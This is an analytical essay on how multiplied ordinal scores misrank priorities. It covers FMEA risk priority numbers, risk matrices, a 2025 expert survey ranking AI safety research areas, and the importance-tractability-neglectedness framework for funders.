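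The sum has only 28 possible values, and up to 75 combinations of ratings share a single value, so it produces even more ties than the product. Another formula that Ciani and colleagues review raises 3 to the power of each rating and adds the results, which gives 220 distinct values. With equal weights, neither formula separates Wheeler's two failures, because both have the ratings 4, 9 and 10, in different orders. Counting ties is a poor way to choose a formula, because a tie is harmless if the tied items are about equally urgent, and a formula can break ties without adding information about the items.

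### The wrong patient in 31st place

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes a ranking of 36 possible failures in lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. The top-ranked failure, with a score of 400 (5 × 8 × 10), was coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily, which makes the tumour move more and enlarges the volume that staff irradiate. Treating the wrong patient ranked 31st, with a score of 40 (10 × 2 × 2), because the team of seven considered it unlikely and easy to catch.

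The low rank is partly reasonable, since identity checks make this error rare. But the centre treats about 350 lung patients a year with this kind of radiotherapy, and Gilmore and Rowbottom worried that staff who relied on the product alone would neglect catastrophic errors in later reviews.

They preferred a three-digit code, a method that Wheeler also recommends. Staff write the ratings side by side, severity first, and sort the results like ordinary numbers. With 1 subtracted from each rating to keep it to a single digit, the wrong patient gets 911 and the coaching error 479. This method is unaffected by recoding but rigid, as is sorting agendas by importance and using tractability only to break ties. A reader of Wheeler's article asked whether 811 is really a higher risk than 799. The code ranks 811 higher because its severity is one point greater, even though the 799 failure is far more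 likely to happen and to escape notice.

### The car industry drops the product

Car makers in Europe and North America used to expect different rating tables from their suppliers. In June 2019 the American industry group AIAG (2019) announced a joint handbook with its German counterpart, the VDA. One of the main changes, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), is that an "action priority" replaces the risk priority number.

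Engineers still rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but they no longer multiply the ratings. Instead, they use a table that assigns high, medium or low priority to each of the 1,000 possible combinations. Gray (2019), AIAG's director of quality products, objected in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* that the old product, the risk priority number, weighted the three factors equally and could not distinguish between combinations that multiply to 80. The new table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. SAE International adopted the method in its own standard, *J1739* (2021). An earlier edition had already put less emphasis on acting whenever the risk priority number passed a threshold.

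A lookup table passes the test of meaningfulness that the product fails, because the engineer uses the ratings only to find the right cell, and relabelling them doesn't change the result. How to trade off severity against occurrence is still a subjective judgement, but the committee has to make it for each cell, where others can see it and object. A foundation could do the same for the 125 combinations on its form. But this would only sort agendas into three classes, without ranking them within each class, so a funder with money for half of the "high" class would still have to choose among the agendas in it.

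### Risk matrices

A risk matrix has only two factors, usually frequency and severity, each divided into a few categories. An organisation labels each cell of the resulting grid low, medium or high risk. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, compared such labels with the quantity they are meant to represent, frequency times severity. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 per cent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

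A risk matrix can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) repeats Cox's example, which uses an American military standard. One tank leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably belong in the top frequency category, but an ounce counts as negligible damage and ten pounds as marginal or critical. The matrix therefore rates the first leak as medium risk and the second as high, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

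Some errors of this kind are unavoidable because of the shape of the cells. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that hazards of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, since a more frequent hazard must be less severe to carry the same risk. The borders between cells are horizontal and vertical, so they cannot follow the curve. Wherever two cells with different labels share an edge, some hazards in the lower-rated cell carry more risk than some in the higher-rated one.

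Cox's most serious result concerns hazards whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so more severe hazards tend to be rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe his two-by-two example, in which frequency and severity always add up to the same number. For instance, that number could be 0.75, with both scales running from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.5 counted as high. A hazard that is high on one factor and low on the other is labeled medium, and one that is low on both is labeled low.

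| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Label | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and common | 0.10 | 0.65 | medium | 0.065 |
| Middling | 0.35 | 0.40 | low | 0.140 |
| Severe and rare | 0.65 | 0.10 | medium | 0.065 |

The middling hazard has the lowest label but more than twice the risk of either of the others. If a hazard's two factors add up to 0.75 and both are at most 0.5, its label is low, each factor is at least 0.25, and the product is at least 0.125. If they add up to 0.75 and one is above 0.5, the label is medium, the other factor is below 0.25, and the product is less than 0.125. So among all such hazards, not just these three, every one labeled medium is a smaller risk than every one labeled low. The matrix gets all of these comparisons wrong, while tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

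Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlations to be common, because organisations work hardest to prevent the most harmful events. Lists of research agendas probably have them too, for a different reason. Few people propose an agenda that is both unimportant and hopeless, so a listed agenda that is weak on one factor tends to be strong on another. The officer's three agendas fit this pattern, with tractability rising from A to C as importance falls. In Woodside and Hendrycks's table, the nine areas with three dots for importance average 1.7 dots for tractability, and the three with two dots for importance average 2.3.

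The categories remain coarse even if analysts assign numbers to them and multiply the numbers. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) gives an example, with numerical values typical of published standards, in which two scenarios can have the same product although their risks differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

### The case for keeping the scores

Rating and multiplying is quick. The radiotherapy team needed about 30 hours of staff time, including a two-hour meeting. Before that meeting, team members had differed by more than five points on at least one rating for half of the failures on the original list. In discussion they found that some had imagined a severe but rare version of an error and others a mild but frequent one. Filling in a shared form can reveal such misunderstandings even if nobody uses the multiplied score. Vatanpour and colleagues defend risk matrices on similar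 grounds, as a way to start a discussion about priorities but not to settle it.

Ratings can also screen out clearly worse options, if the categories are suitable. Cox's minimum requirement for a matrix was that every hazard in a red cell be a greater risk than every hazard in a green one. Suppose that a three-by-three matrix divides both scales into equal thirds from 0 to 1, with red only in the top corner and green only along the lowest row and column. Every red hazard then has a risk of at least 4/9, and every green one has a risk of at most 1/3. A hazard in a yellow cell, however, can be a smaller risk than some green hazards or a greater risk than some red ones. This calculation requires both scales to start at a true zero, and a form with boxes from 1 to 5 doesn't have one.

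Some evidence suggests that the labels can agree with quantitative estimates. Vatanpour and colleagues put twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit into a matrix with logarithmic scales. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, so Cox's problem could have arisen, but every infection labelled medium had a higher calculated risk than every infection labelled low. The low category still covered a thousandfold range of risk, and reversals appeared when the researchers added invented data points based on the same trend. The severity figures in the quantitative estimates also came from the same judgements as the severity categories, which makes the agreement weaker evidence for the labels.

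Comparisons with real incidents are less encouraging, but not decisive. Shebl and colleagues studied two hospital teams that had rated possible failures in the use of two antibiotics. The teams' occurrence ratings bore little relation to how often staff reported such failures, and the teams had overlooked omitted doses, the most commonly reported type. But reporting systems miss most errors, and only 22 incidents were suitable for the comparison. At the radiotherapy centre, five of the listed failures accounted for 18 of the 25 incidents that the team had foreseen. Those five had risk priority numbers between 54 and 96, far below the 400, 360 and 320 given to three other failures. However, those three all had the worst possible detectability rating, so they may have gone unnoticed and unreported when they occurred.

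Some specialists accept the objections but still multiply ratings. Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026), in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, compared three ways of checking proton therapy plans against 44 possible failures. Checks based on the machine's log files cut the total score by 40.3 per cent, physical measurements by 34.7 per cent and an independent dose calculation by 8.5 per cent. They concede that multiplying ordinal ratings is not strictly valid, so they use the same scoring rules throughout and draw conclusions only from patterns across many failures. These precautions are sensible, but assigning different numbers to the ratings might still reverse the order of the first two methods. The third method is so far behind that a change in its rank seems less likely.

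### Symptoms to look for in a ranking of agendas

A funder can check a multiplied ranking for the same faults before relying on it:

- Very different agendas have the same score. The 125 combinations on the officer's form give only 30 products, and an agenda rated 5, 1 and 4 ties with one rated 1, 5 and 4. Read the ratings behind each tie and ask whether the agendas really deserve equal treatment.
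- An agenda that the raters consider vital is near the bottom, or a minor one is at the top. Ask them to defend its place without mentioning the score.
- A change of one point moves an agenda several places. One point of tractability is worth 25 to agenda A, 16 to B and 9 to C.
- Most ratings are the same two numbers. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* cites an analysis by the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard in which 75 per cent of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If all three ratings are 3 or 4, the only possible products are 27, 36, 48 and 64.
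- High ratings on one factor go with low ratings on another. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns, and distrust small differences in score if it is clearly negative.
- Equal steps on the form stand for very unequal steps in the world. Ask what a 2 and a 4 for neglectedness mean in researchers or dollars.
- Good candidates are missing. The radiotherapy team failed to foresee 13 of 38 incidents, many of them delays, perhaps because it had concentrated on harms that were easy to score. Ask which agendas nobody proposed because they would have been awkward to rate.

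## Testing a published ranking: the 2025 survey of 105 research areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranked areas of research on AI reliability and security, a field that covers most alignment work, by multiplying ratings of importance and tractability. It reports the average ratings and number of raters for each ranked area, so readers can check how much the order depends on the numbers assigned to the answers and how much it depends on who answered.

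### The questions and the top five

O'Brien and colleagues divided the field into 105 areas in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers to take the survey, mainly people who had written papers on those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them responded. Each respondent picked the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas in those categories.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million or so over two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements". Respondents could choose one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or say that they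 didn't know.

O'Brien and colleagues numbered the five answers 1 to 5, averaged them for each area and multiplied the two averages. They call the result "promise", and it can be at most 25. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either factor, which left 76. These are the top five:

| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns (forecasting what larger models will be able to do) | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
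| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests of whether models can deceive, scheme, persuade or recognise their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents built on language models | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Evaluations of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The ranking leaves out every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models because they had too few raters, so a missing area is not necessarily a poor one. Accountability, for example, was one of the two areas Critch scored highest for helpfulness in 2020.

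### Agreement does not measure size

Suppose one expert is certain that an area would remove 5 per cent of the risk, and she considers 5 per cent significant. She would strongly agree with the importance statement. Another expert thinks a different area has an even chance of removing half the risk or none of it. He may well tick "neutral", although he expects five times as much benefit. The answers measure how confident respondents are that the benefit is "significant", and each respondent sets their own threshold for that.

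The product can be read charitably as a probability, but the survey's scale doesn't fit that reading well. If the two answers stood for independent probabilities, multiplying them would give the chance that the money brings significant progress and that a full solution would matter. O'Brien and colleagues come close to this reading when they summarise importance as the "likelihood to significantly reduce AI harms". But "strongly disagree" should then be near zero, and on their form it is a fifth of the maximum. An area that everybody considered vital but hopeless would score 5 × 1 = 5, which is higher than the last area in the published table, at 4.67. Numbering the answers from 0 to 4 would suit the probability reading better, but it still would not distinguish a barely significant benefit from an enormous one.

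Surveys can ask for quantities instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in several rounds, a method called a Delphi study. They judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to lead to catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if business continued as usual. If people took pragmatic measures against the risks, the experts judged only five to be that likely to do so. But the experts rated risks, so we can't tell from their answers how much any line of research would help.

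The agree-disagree format also introduces acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) points to more than five decades of research on this tendency. If the same people had rated all 105 areas, acquiescence would have raised every average and barely changed the ranking. But different people rated different areas, so an area can rank higher just because its raters are more inclined to agree.

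### Moving the zero

Subtracting 1 from every answer lowers every average by 1, so anyone can use the published averages to recompute the ranking for a form numbered 0 to 4. Subtracting 3 gives the ranking for −2 to +2, a common way of coding agreement that puts "neutral" at zero. For "mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning" (how large language models reason, and where they fail), the product is 5.00 × 3.50 = 17.50 on the original scale of 1 to 5, 4.00 × 2.50 = 10.00 on 0 to 4, and 2.00 × 0.50 = 1.00 on −2 to +2.

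| Area | Average importance, tractability | 1 to 5 | 0 to 4 | −2 to +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and scaling patterns | 5.00, 4.25 | 21.25 (1st) | 13.00 (1st) | 2.50 (1st) |
| Agent oversight | 4.67, 4.22 | 19.70 (4th) | 11.81 (4th) | 2.04 (4th) |
| Limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00, 3.50 | 17.50 (joint 12th) | 10.00 (14th) | 1.00 (joint 18th) |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75, 2.75 | 13.06 (44th) | 6.56 (48th) | −0.44 (75th) |
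| Feature and circuit analysis (finding which parts of a network do what) | 3.43, 3.17 | 10.86 (60th) | 5.26 (59th) | 0.07 (56th) |
| Loss landscape analysis (the geometry of how networks learn) | 2.00, 2.33 | 4.67 (76th) | 1.33 (76th) | 0.67 (30th) |

The top ten areas keep the same order under all three codings, which counts in the survey's favour. This is partly because five of the ten have the same average tractability, 4.25, and differ only in importance, so no change of zero can reorder those five. The other five are also well above neutral on both factors. But moving the zero for importance alone swaps the second and third areas, with weapons evaluations scoring 15.89 and deception 15.94.

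Ranks are less stable for areas whose importance and tractability scores are far apart. LLM reasoning, one of the fifteen areas that O'Brien and colleagues list as "most promising", falls from a tie for 12th place to last of the fifteen when neutral counts as zero. All three of its importance raters strongly agreed that it was important, but its tractability score is only half a point above neutral. Access control, which four raters thought important but hard to advance with $10 million, drops almost to the bottom of the whole table.

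Loss landscape analysis rises 46 places because its raters disagreed with both statements, and multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. It now ranks above feature and circuit analysis, which has much better averages on both factors, so this ranking is not a sound basis for funding research. The −2 to +2 coding is fine for recording who agreed and who didn't, but multiplying its scores is not meaningful. The 1 to 5 coding avoids this problem because all its numbers are positive, but that doesn't make its zero point, one step below "strongly disagree", the right one.

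### Uneven steps need the individual answers

We can't test a coding with unequal steps from the averages alone. Suppose we apply 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, the coding that made agenda C win on the foundation officer's form, to both factors. "Control mechanisms for untrusted models", 15th in the table, averages 4.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, with four raters for each. All four might have ticked "agree" for importance, which gives a new average of 4.00, or three might have strongly agreed and one strongly disagreed, which gives 7.75. Tractability is similarly uncertain, so the new product could be as low as 22 or as high as 62.

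For agent oversight, O'Brien and colleagues also published the variances, and only one set of answers fits them. On importance, seven raters strongly agreed, one agreed and one was neutral. On tractability, three strongly agreed, five agreed and one was neutral. The new product is about 50, so whether agent oversight still ranks above control depends on answers that only the survey team has.

Such a steep coding is probably unrealistic. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) ran experiments on how people use answer scales and found only mild departures from equal steps. Their measure of unevenness runs from 0 (all steps equal) to 1 (the whole scale is a single jump), and the coding 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 scores about 0.56. A coding with the same shape but an unevenness of 0.1 would be 1, 1.9, 2.8, 3.7, 5. It gives agent oversight a score of 18.6 and control a score between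 14.9 and 16.9, so agent oversight still ranks above control.

Kaiser and Lepinteur also re-ran more than 40,000 published estimates. The direction of an effect mostly stayed the same under plausible recodings of the scales, but the relative size of two effects often changed. By analogy, when the gap between two areas' averages is wide, we can say fairly safely which area is rated higher, but not that it is 30 per cent more promising. Their scales measured things like life satisfaction, trust and attitudes to risk, so the evidence applies only loosely to ratings of research.

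### Three people at the top and three at the bottom

A different group of experts would have given different averages. The variances show roughly how different, if one treats the respondents as a random draw from a larger pool of experts. Write *I* and *T* for an area's two averages, *s*² for the variance of the answers on a factor and *n* for the number of raters. If the errors in the two averages are independent, the standard error of the product (its typical error from sampling) is approximately

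√( *T*² × *s*²ᵢ / *nᵢ* + *I*² × *s*²ₜ / *nₜ* )

where the small letters i and t mark importance and tractability. For agent oversight, the variances are 0.50 and 0.44, with nine raters on each factor. The two terms come to about 0.99 and 1.06, and the square root of their sum is 1.4. A rough 95 per cent range is 1.96 standard errors either side of 19.70, or 16.9 to 22.5. The scores of all fifteen "most promising" areas fall inside it.

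O'Brien and colleagues published variances for only fifteen areas, the five with the most agreement and the ten with the least. The same calculation for six of them gives:

| Area | Raters (importance, tractability) | Promise | Standard error | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent oversight | 9, 9 | 19.70 | 1.4 | 16.9 to 22.5 |
| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 16, 16 | 18.59 | 0.8 | 17.0 to 20.2 |
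| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 14, 15 | 17.40 | 1.0 | 15.4 to 19.4 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12, 12 | 13.06 | 2.5 | 8.2 to 17.9 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 7, 6 | 10.86 | 2.9 | 5.2 to 16.6 |
| Causal incentives (formal models of what an AI system has reason to do) | 10, 10 | 8.41 | 1.8 | 4.9 to 11.9 |

Latent capabilities had more raters than any other area, and its raters largely agreed. Even so, with all other scores held fixed, it could rank anywhere from 3rd to 16th. Feature and circuit analysis could rank anywhere from 19th to 75th.

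These ranges are too narrow. The factor 1.96 is meant for large samples, and it should be about 2.3 with nine raters and 4.3 with three. The errors in the two averages are also probably not independent, since the same people gave both ratings and someone enthusiastic about an area may inflate both. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors would raise the standard error for agent oversight from 1.4 to about 1.8.

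The formula fails for the smallest samples. The three people who rated the importance of emergence and scaling patterns all strongly agreed, so their answers have zero variance and the formula treats their average of 5.00 as exact. A fourth rater answering "neutral" would have lowered the average to 4.50 and the area's score to 19.13, moving it from first place to a tie for fourth with evaluations of hacking ability.

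Small samples also tend to produce extreme averages, because a few unusual answers can dominate them. Wainer, in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, describes centuries of havoc caused by ignoring how variation depends on sample size. The eight areas in the survey with only three importance ratings rank 1st, 2nd, 12th, 68th, 70th, 74th, 75th and 76th, with none in the 55 places between 12th and 68th.

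Sample size is only part of the explanation, because the eight are not a random selection. Four of the lowest come from a single category, the general theory of deep learning, and the same three people probably rated all of them. Those three chose the category as their own field, yet disagreed that solving its problems would significantly reduce severe harm. Criticism from insiders is more believable than praise, but this is the opinion of only three people.

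### Who answered

The survey drew on 53 experts. Health researchers have studied how many experts are enough for the CHNRI method, in which a large group of experts scores research ideas against several criteria. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) drew random samples of different sizes from 91 experts who had scored 205 ideas about newborn health. With 45 people, the ranking of all the ideas had a typical correlation of 0.95 with the full group's ranking. With 55, about 15 of the top 20 ideas matched, and adding more people made little difference.

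But in that exercise each expert scored the whole list, except for questions they felt unable to answer. In the AI survey, 53 people made 546 assessments, an average of about five per area. The smallest samples that Yoshida and colleagues tried had 15 people, and typically matched 12 of the top 20. Only a few of the AI areas had at least 15 raters.

Random samples also can't show what happens when a particular kind of expert stays away. Yoshida and colleagues found that experts in high-income countries and those in poorer ones shared only 8 of their top 20 ideas. They call low response and self-selection an unresolved uncertainty in the method. According to Part VII of the same series, *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, the usual response rates of 30 to 70 per cent risk significant bias. About 10 per cent of the invited AI researchers responded.

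O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They had hoped for more respondents, and they ask readers to treat the results as directional and as one piece of evidence among many. They asked people to rate areas they knew, partly so that any bias towards one's own work would be spread evenly over the list. But because the survey was anonymous, they couldn't check whether the bias was even. People who think their own field is a waste of time have often left it, so most areas were probably rated by people sympathetic to them, and the degree of sympathy probably varied between areas.

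### Slips in the published results

The fifteen "most promising" areas do not match the rule that O'Brien and colleagues give for choosing them. The rule requires an average of at least 4 on both factors, but the list includes safety in multi-agent interactions, which averages 3.86 on tractability, and the limits of LLM reasoning, which averages 3.50. Fifteen areas in the full table do meet the rule, but two of them, communication protocols between agents and pluralistic value alignment, are missing from the list.

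Some ranks differ between the survey's text and its table. Latent capabilities rank 7th in the text and 6th in the table, and evaluation methodology ranks 12th in the text and 14th in the table. Removing the two areas that miss the cut-off would put evaluation methodology 12th in the table, so the text may describe an earlier, filtered list. The tractability score for multi-agent security is 4.14 in the text and 4.00 in the table, and the higher score would move the area from 8th place to 6th.

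None of these errors changes the general picture, but small errors can change an area's rank in this part of the table, where less than 2.4 points separate 7th place from 19th.

### From the scores to the advice

Some of the funding advice goes beyond what the respondents rated. *Expert Survey*, the summary from O'Brien's think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends dangerous-capability evaluations, scalable oversight tools and multi-agent work as "currently undercapitalized relative to risk", but the survey had no question on neglectedness. Five respondents said in their own words that a lack of funding for top talent was the main bottleneck in the highest-ranked areas, which is a useful lead but doesn't measure neglect across 76 areas.

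The recommendation of scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check directly) is odder. The survey's category for it has five areas, and the highest-ranked, debate between models, is 32nd overall. Perhaps IAPS meant agent oversight, which is in another category.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for security work such as access control and supply-chain integrity, because respondents rated it important but not tractable with $10 million. A larger budget may help, but respondents weren't asked what $100 million would achieve, and that may not be enough either.

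A later ranking, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), includes the missing factor. Its cost-effectiveness score combines importance, the effort an area requires and how far people are already addressing it. The panel was again small. Fourteen workshop participants scored the areas, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to implement.

Some of the ratings are also out of date. O'Brien and colleagues noted at publication that new problems had already appeared, especially with models that reason at length before answering. The two-year period in the tractability question ends in early 2027, so a funder could soon check whether the areas that received money made the progress that the raters expected.

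### Which comparisons hold up

Rankings based on far more data have a milder form of the same problem. *csranks* (2024), which introduces software for estimating ranks, uses countries' average PISA school test scores as an example. The United Kingdom ranks 13th in mathematics, but even with thousands of pupils taking the test, its true rank could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd. Chandra and Xie (2025) explain in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* that wrong orderings are especially likely where the true values are close together, as they may well be among the survey's top twenty.

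*Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) describes how to order items whose scores have ranges. One item ranks above another only if its whole range lies above the other's, and items whose ranges overlap stay unordered. The six areas with standard errors in the table above form 15 pairs. On the rough ranges given there, agent oversight and latent capabilities each rank above both feature and circuit analysis and causal incentives, and evaluation methodology ranks above causal incentives. The other ten pairs are undecided. For all six ranges to hold at once, each must be widened to about 2.6 standard errors either side. Then the only orderings left are those placing agent oversight, latent capabilities and evaluation methodology above causal incentives.

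The score range for verifiable architectures overlaps with those of all five other areas, even with twelve raters. The area's average importance rating is close to "agree", but the variance is so large that at least one rater must have strongly disagreed. A funder would learn more from asking raters on both sides for their reasons than from the area's rank of 45th.

So the survey supports broad tiers. Its respondents rated monitoring agents and evaluating dangerous capabilities well above causal incentives, by more than a few unusual raters or the choice between a 1 to 5 and a 0 to 4 scale could explain. Ranks within the upper tier mean very little, and the scores give a funder no good reason to prefer the 4th area to the 14th.

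Multiplying the scores adds almost nothing to the verdicts that hold up. In all five of those pairs, the winner has the higher average on both importance and tractability, so a funder could have reached the same verdicts by comparing each average separately.

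## Defining factors so that their product is good done per dollar

Every ranking so far started with ratings and then multiplied them. A funder can instead start with the quantity she wants to know, the good that an extra dollar would do, and split it into factors that are easier to estimate. Multiplying the factors gives that quantity, so the multiplication needs no separate defence and the answer has a unit.

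### From three questions to a formula

Holden Karnofsky developed the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework around 2013 at the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the EA Forum. In *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell (2013) planned to ask what the problem was, what might be done about it and who else was working on it. It wanted causes that received unusually little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability. A first look at a cause would take about 20 hours. The plan included no scores or formula.

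A formula came out of work on a different question. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, asked what an extra dollar is worth when it goes into a problem such as nuclear fusion, which might need a little more research or a thousand times more. If nobody knows even the order of magnitude, doubling total spending from $1 billion to $2 billion is about as likely to bring the solution as doubling it from $10 billion to $20 billion. The chance that the next dollar solves the problem is then *k*/*z*, where *z* is the money spent so far and *k* is a constant that depends on how likely success is within some range of spending. If *B* is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, the expected return on the dollar is

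*kB*/*z*.

*B* corresponds to importance, 1/*z* to neglectedness and *k* to tractability. Cotton-Barratt did not set out to reproduce the three factors, and took the match as some evidence that they were sound.

For a quick estimate, Cotton-Barratt replaces *z* with annual spending. Suppose the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion, a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50 per cent chance of finding it by the time total spending is 100 times today's. Then *k* is 0.5 divided by the natural logarithm of 100, or about 0.11, and each extra dollar yields about $22 of benefit. If the same 50 per cent chance required 10,000 times today's spending, the return would fall only by half, to $11, because *k* depends on the logarithm of that multiple. Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability may matter less than the other two factors. The exception is a problem with almost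 no chance of ever being solved, such as building a perpetual motion machine.

### Three ratios whose units cancel

The general version is in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, worked it out with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. It uses the names scale and solvability for importance and tractability, and defines the factors as ratios:

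- importance = good done / share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved / proportional increase in resources
- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "share of the problem solved" and "proportional increase in resources", because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The product is good done per extra dollar.

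Neglectedness is the easiest of the three factors to calculate because it is 1 divided by current spending. In a field that spends $10 million a year, for example, one more dollar increases spending by one ten-millionth.

All three factors have a true zero, so comparing their products is meaningful. Measurement theory alone leaves the exponents open, but these definitions require each exponent to be 1. The units would not cancel if the officer took the square root of neglectedness or squared tractability.

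### Adding scores instead of multiplying them

Global problems differ enormously on these factors. 80,000 Hours notes that about $300 billion a year goes to health in poorer countries and under $100 million to efforts against factory farming, a ratio of more than 3,000. It therefore scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two more points mean ten times as much. Because the scores are logarithms, adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities.

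Here are two invented problems, scored with the published rubric:

| Factor | Problem P | Score | Problem Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance: reduction in extinction risk if solved | 1% | 14 | 0.1% | 12 |
| Tractability: share solved by doubling the effort | 1% | 4 | 10% | 6 |
| Neglectedness: present spending a year | $10 million | 8 | $100 million | 6 |
| Total | | 26 | | 24 |

Doubling the work on P costs $10 million a year and should achieve 1 per cent of a 1 per cent reduction in risk, which is a 0.01 per cent reduction. Doubling the work on Q should achieve the same reduction but costs $100 million. P therefore does ten times as much good per dollar, as the two-point gap indicates.

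Yet 80,000 Hours would consider this too close to call. It is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the totals differ by at least 4 points, a factor of 100. It treats gaps of 3 points or fewer, a factor of up to about 32, as too small to be sure of. Each score is imprecise, and adding three of them makes the total more so. Some of its totals imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, but it does not believe that either, partly because an extreme score may be a mistake.

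Ratings from 1 to 5 can't represent differences this large, because two agendas can differ by at most five to one on each factor and 125 to one on the product of three. Arb Research's staff estimates for iterative alignment and unlearning differ by a factor of at least ten. If each point on the scale stands for a value several times larger than the last, the ratings are logarithms and should be added rather than multiplied.

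Multiplying logarithmic scores can rank a much worse problem above a better one. P's scores multiply to 448. Another problem, scored 10, 6 and 8, has a total of 24, so it does a tenth as much good per dollar as P, but its scores multiply to 480.

The foundation officer could replace the boxes on her form with estimates like these, again invented:

| Agenda | Percentage points of extinction risk removed if completed | Share completed by doubling the effort | Spending a year | Percentage points removed per extra $1 million | Total score |
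|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1% | $2 million | 0.0025 | 26.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 3% | $5 million | 0.0012 | 26.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 10% | $20 million | 0.0005 | 25.4 |

A is now five times as good as C, whereas her boxes scored them 50 and 45. The order would be the same in euros. Her figures are still guesses, but a colleague can look up whether agenda A really receives $2 million a year, but not whether it deserves a 5 for neglectedness. The whole table still lies within 1.4 points, which 80,000 Hours would consider too small a gap to separate first place from last.

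### Do weights have a place?

*Strategic Cause Selection* describes how Coefficient Giving, the foundation that grew out of Karnofsky's project and was previously called Open Philanthropy, now uses the three criteria. Over a decade, the foundation has come to put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability. This is strange if the factors are defined so that their product is good done per dollar, because doubling tractability then doubles the good done per dollar, whatever anybody's priorities are.

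The criteria can be imperfect stand-ins for the ratios. Emily Oehlsen, a managing director at the foundation, treats them as proxies for cost-effectiveness where a direct estimate is too difficult, "not as a separate set of desiderata". Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, adds that tractability is usually the hardest to assess and that many causes end up in a vague middle range. If half of the variation in tractability scores is error, a sensible estimate is halfway between each score and the average. On a logarithmic scale, this has the same effect as giving tractability half weight. In the example above, it would widen P's lead over Q from 2 points to 3. The weight corrects for bad measurement and should return to 1 as the estimates improve.

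### Keeping the problem the same

The units cancel only if "the problem" means the same thing in all three ratios. Suppose problem P consists of ten equal parts, each with a tenth of the danger and a tenth of the budget. One part scores 12 for importance, 4 for tractability and 10 for neglectedness, for a total of 26, the same as the whole problem. A careless rater may combine the importance score of 14 for the whole problem with a neglectedness score based on the $1 million budget of a single part, giving a total of 28 and overstating the good done per dollar by a factor of ten.

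This mistake is easy to make with research agendas. An agenda's name often refers to a large danger, such as AI systems that deceive their operators, while its headcount covers only the few people who use one technique. In that case, a rater should ask how much of the danger that technique could remove.

Real problems rarely divide into equal parts. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones. For example, malaria looks more pressing than global health simply because it is one of the most promising parts of global health. An advocate can therefore raise an agenda's score by defining it to include only the best work. Comparing agendas of similar breadth reduces this advantage.

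If nobody works on a problem, its neglectedness is infinite and its tractability is zero, because doubling zero effort adds no effort. The product is then undefined. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming at least $1 million a year of effort unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise.

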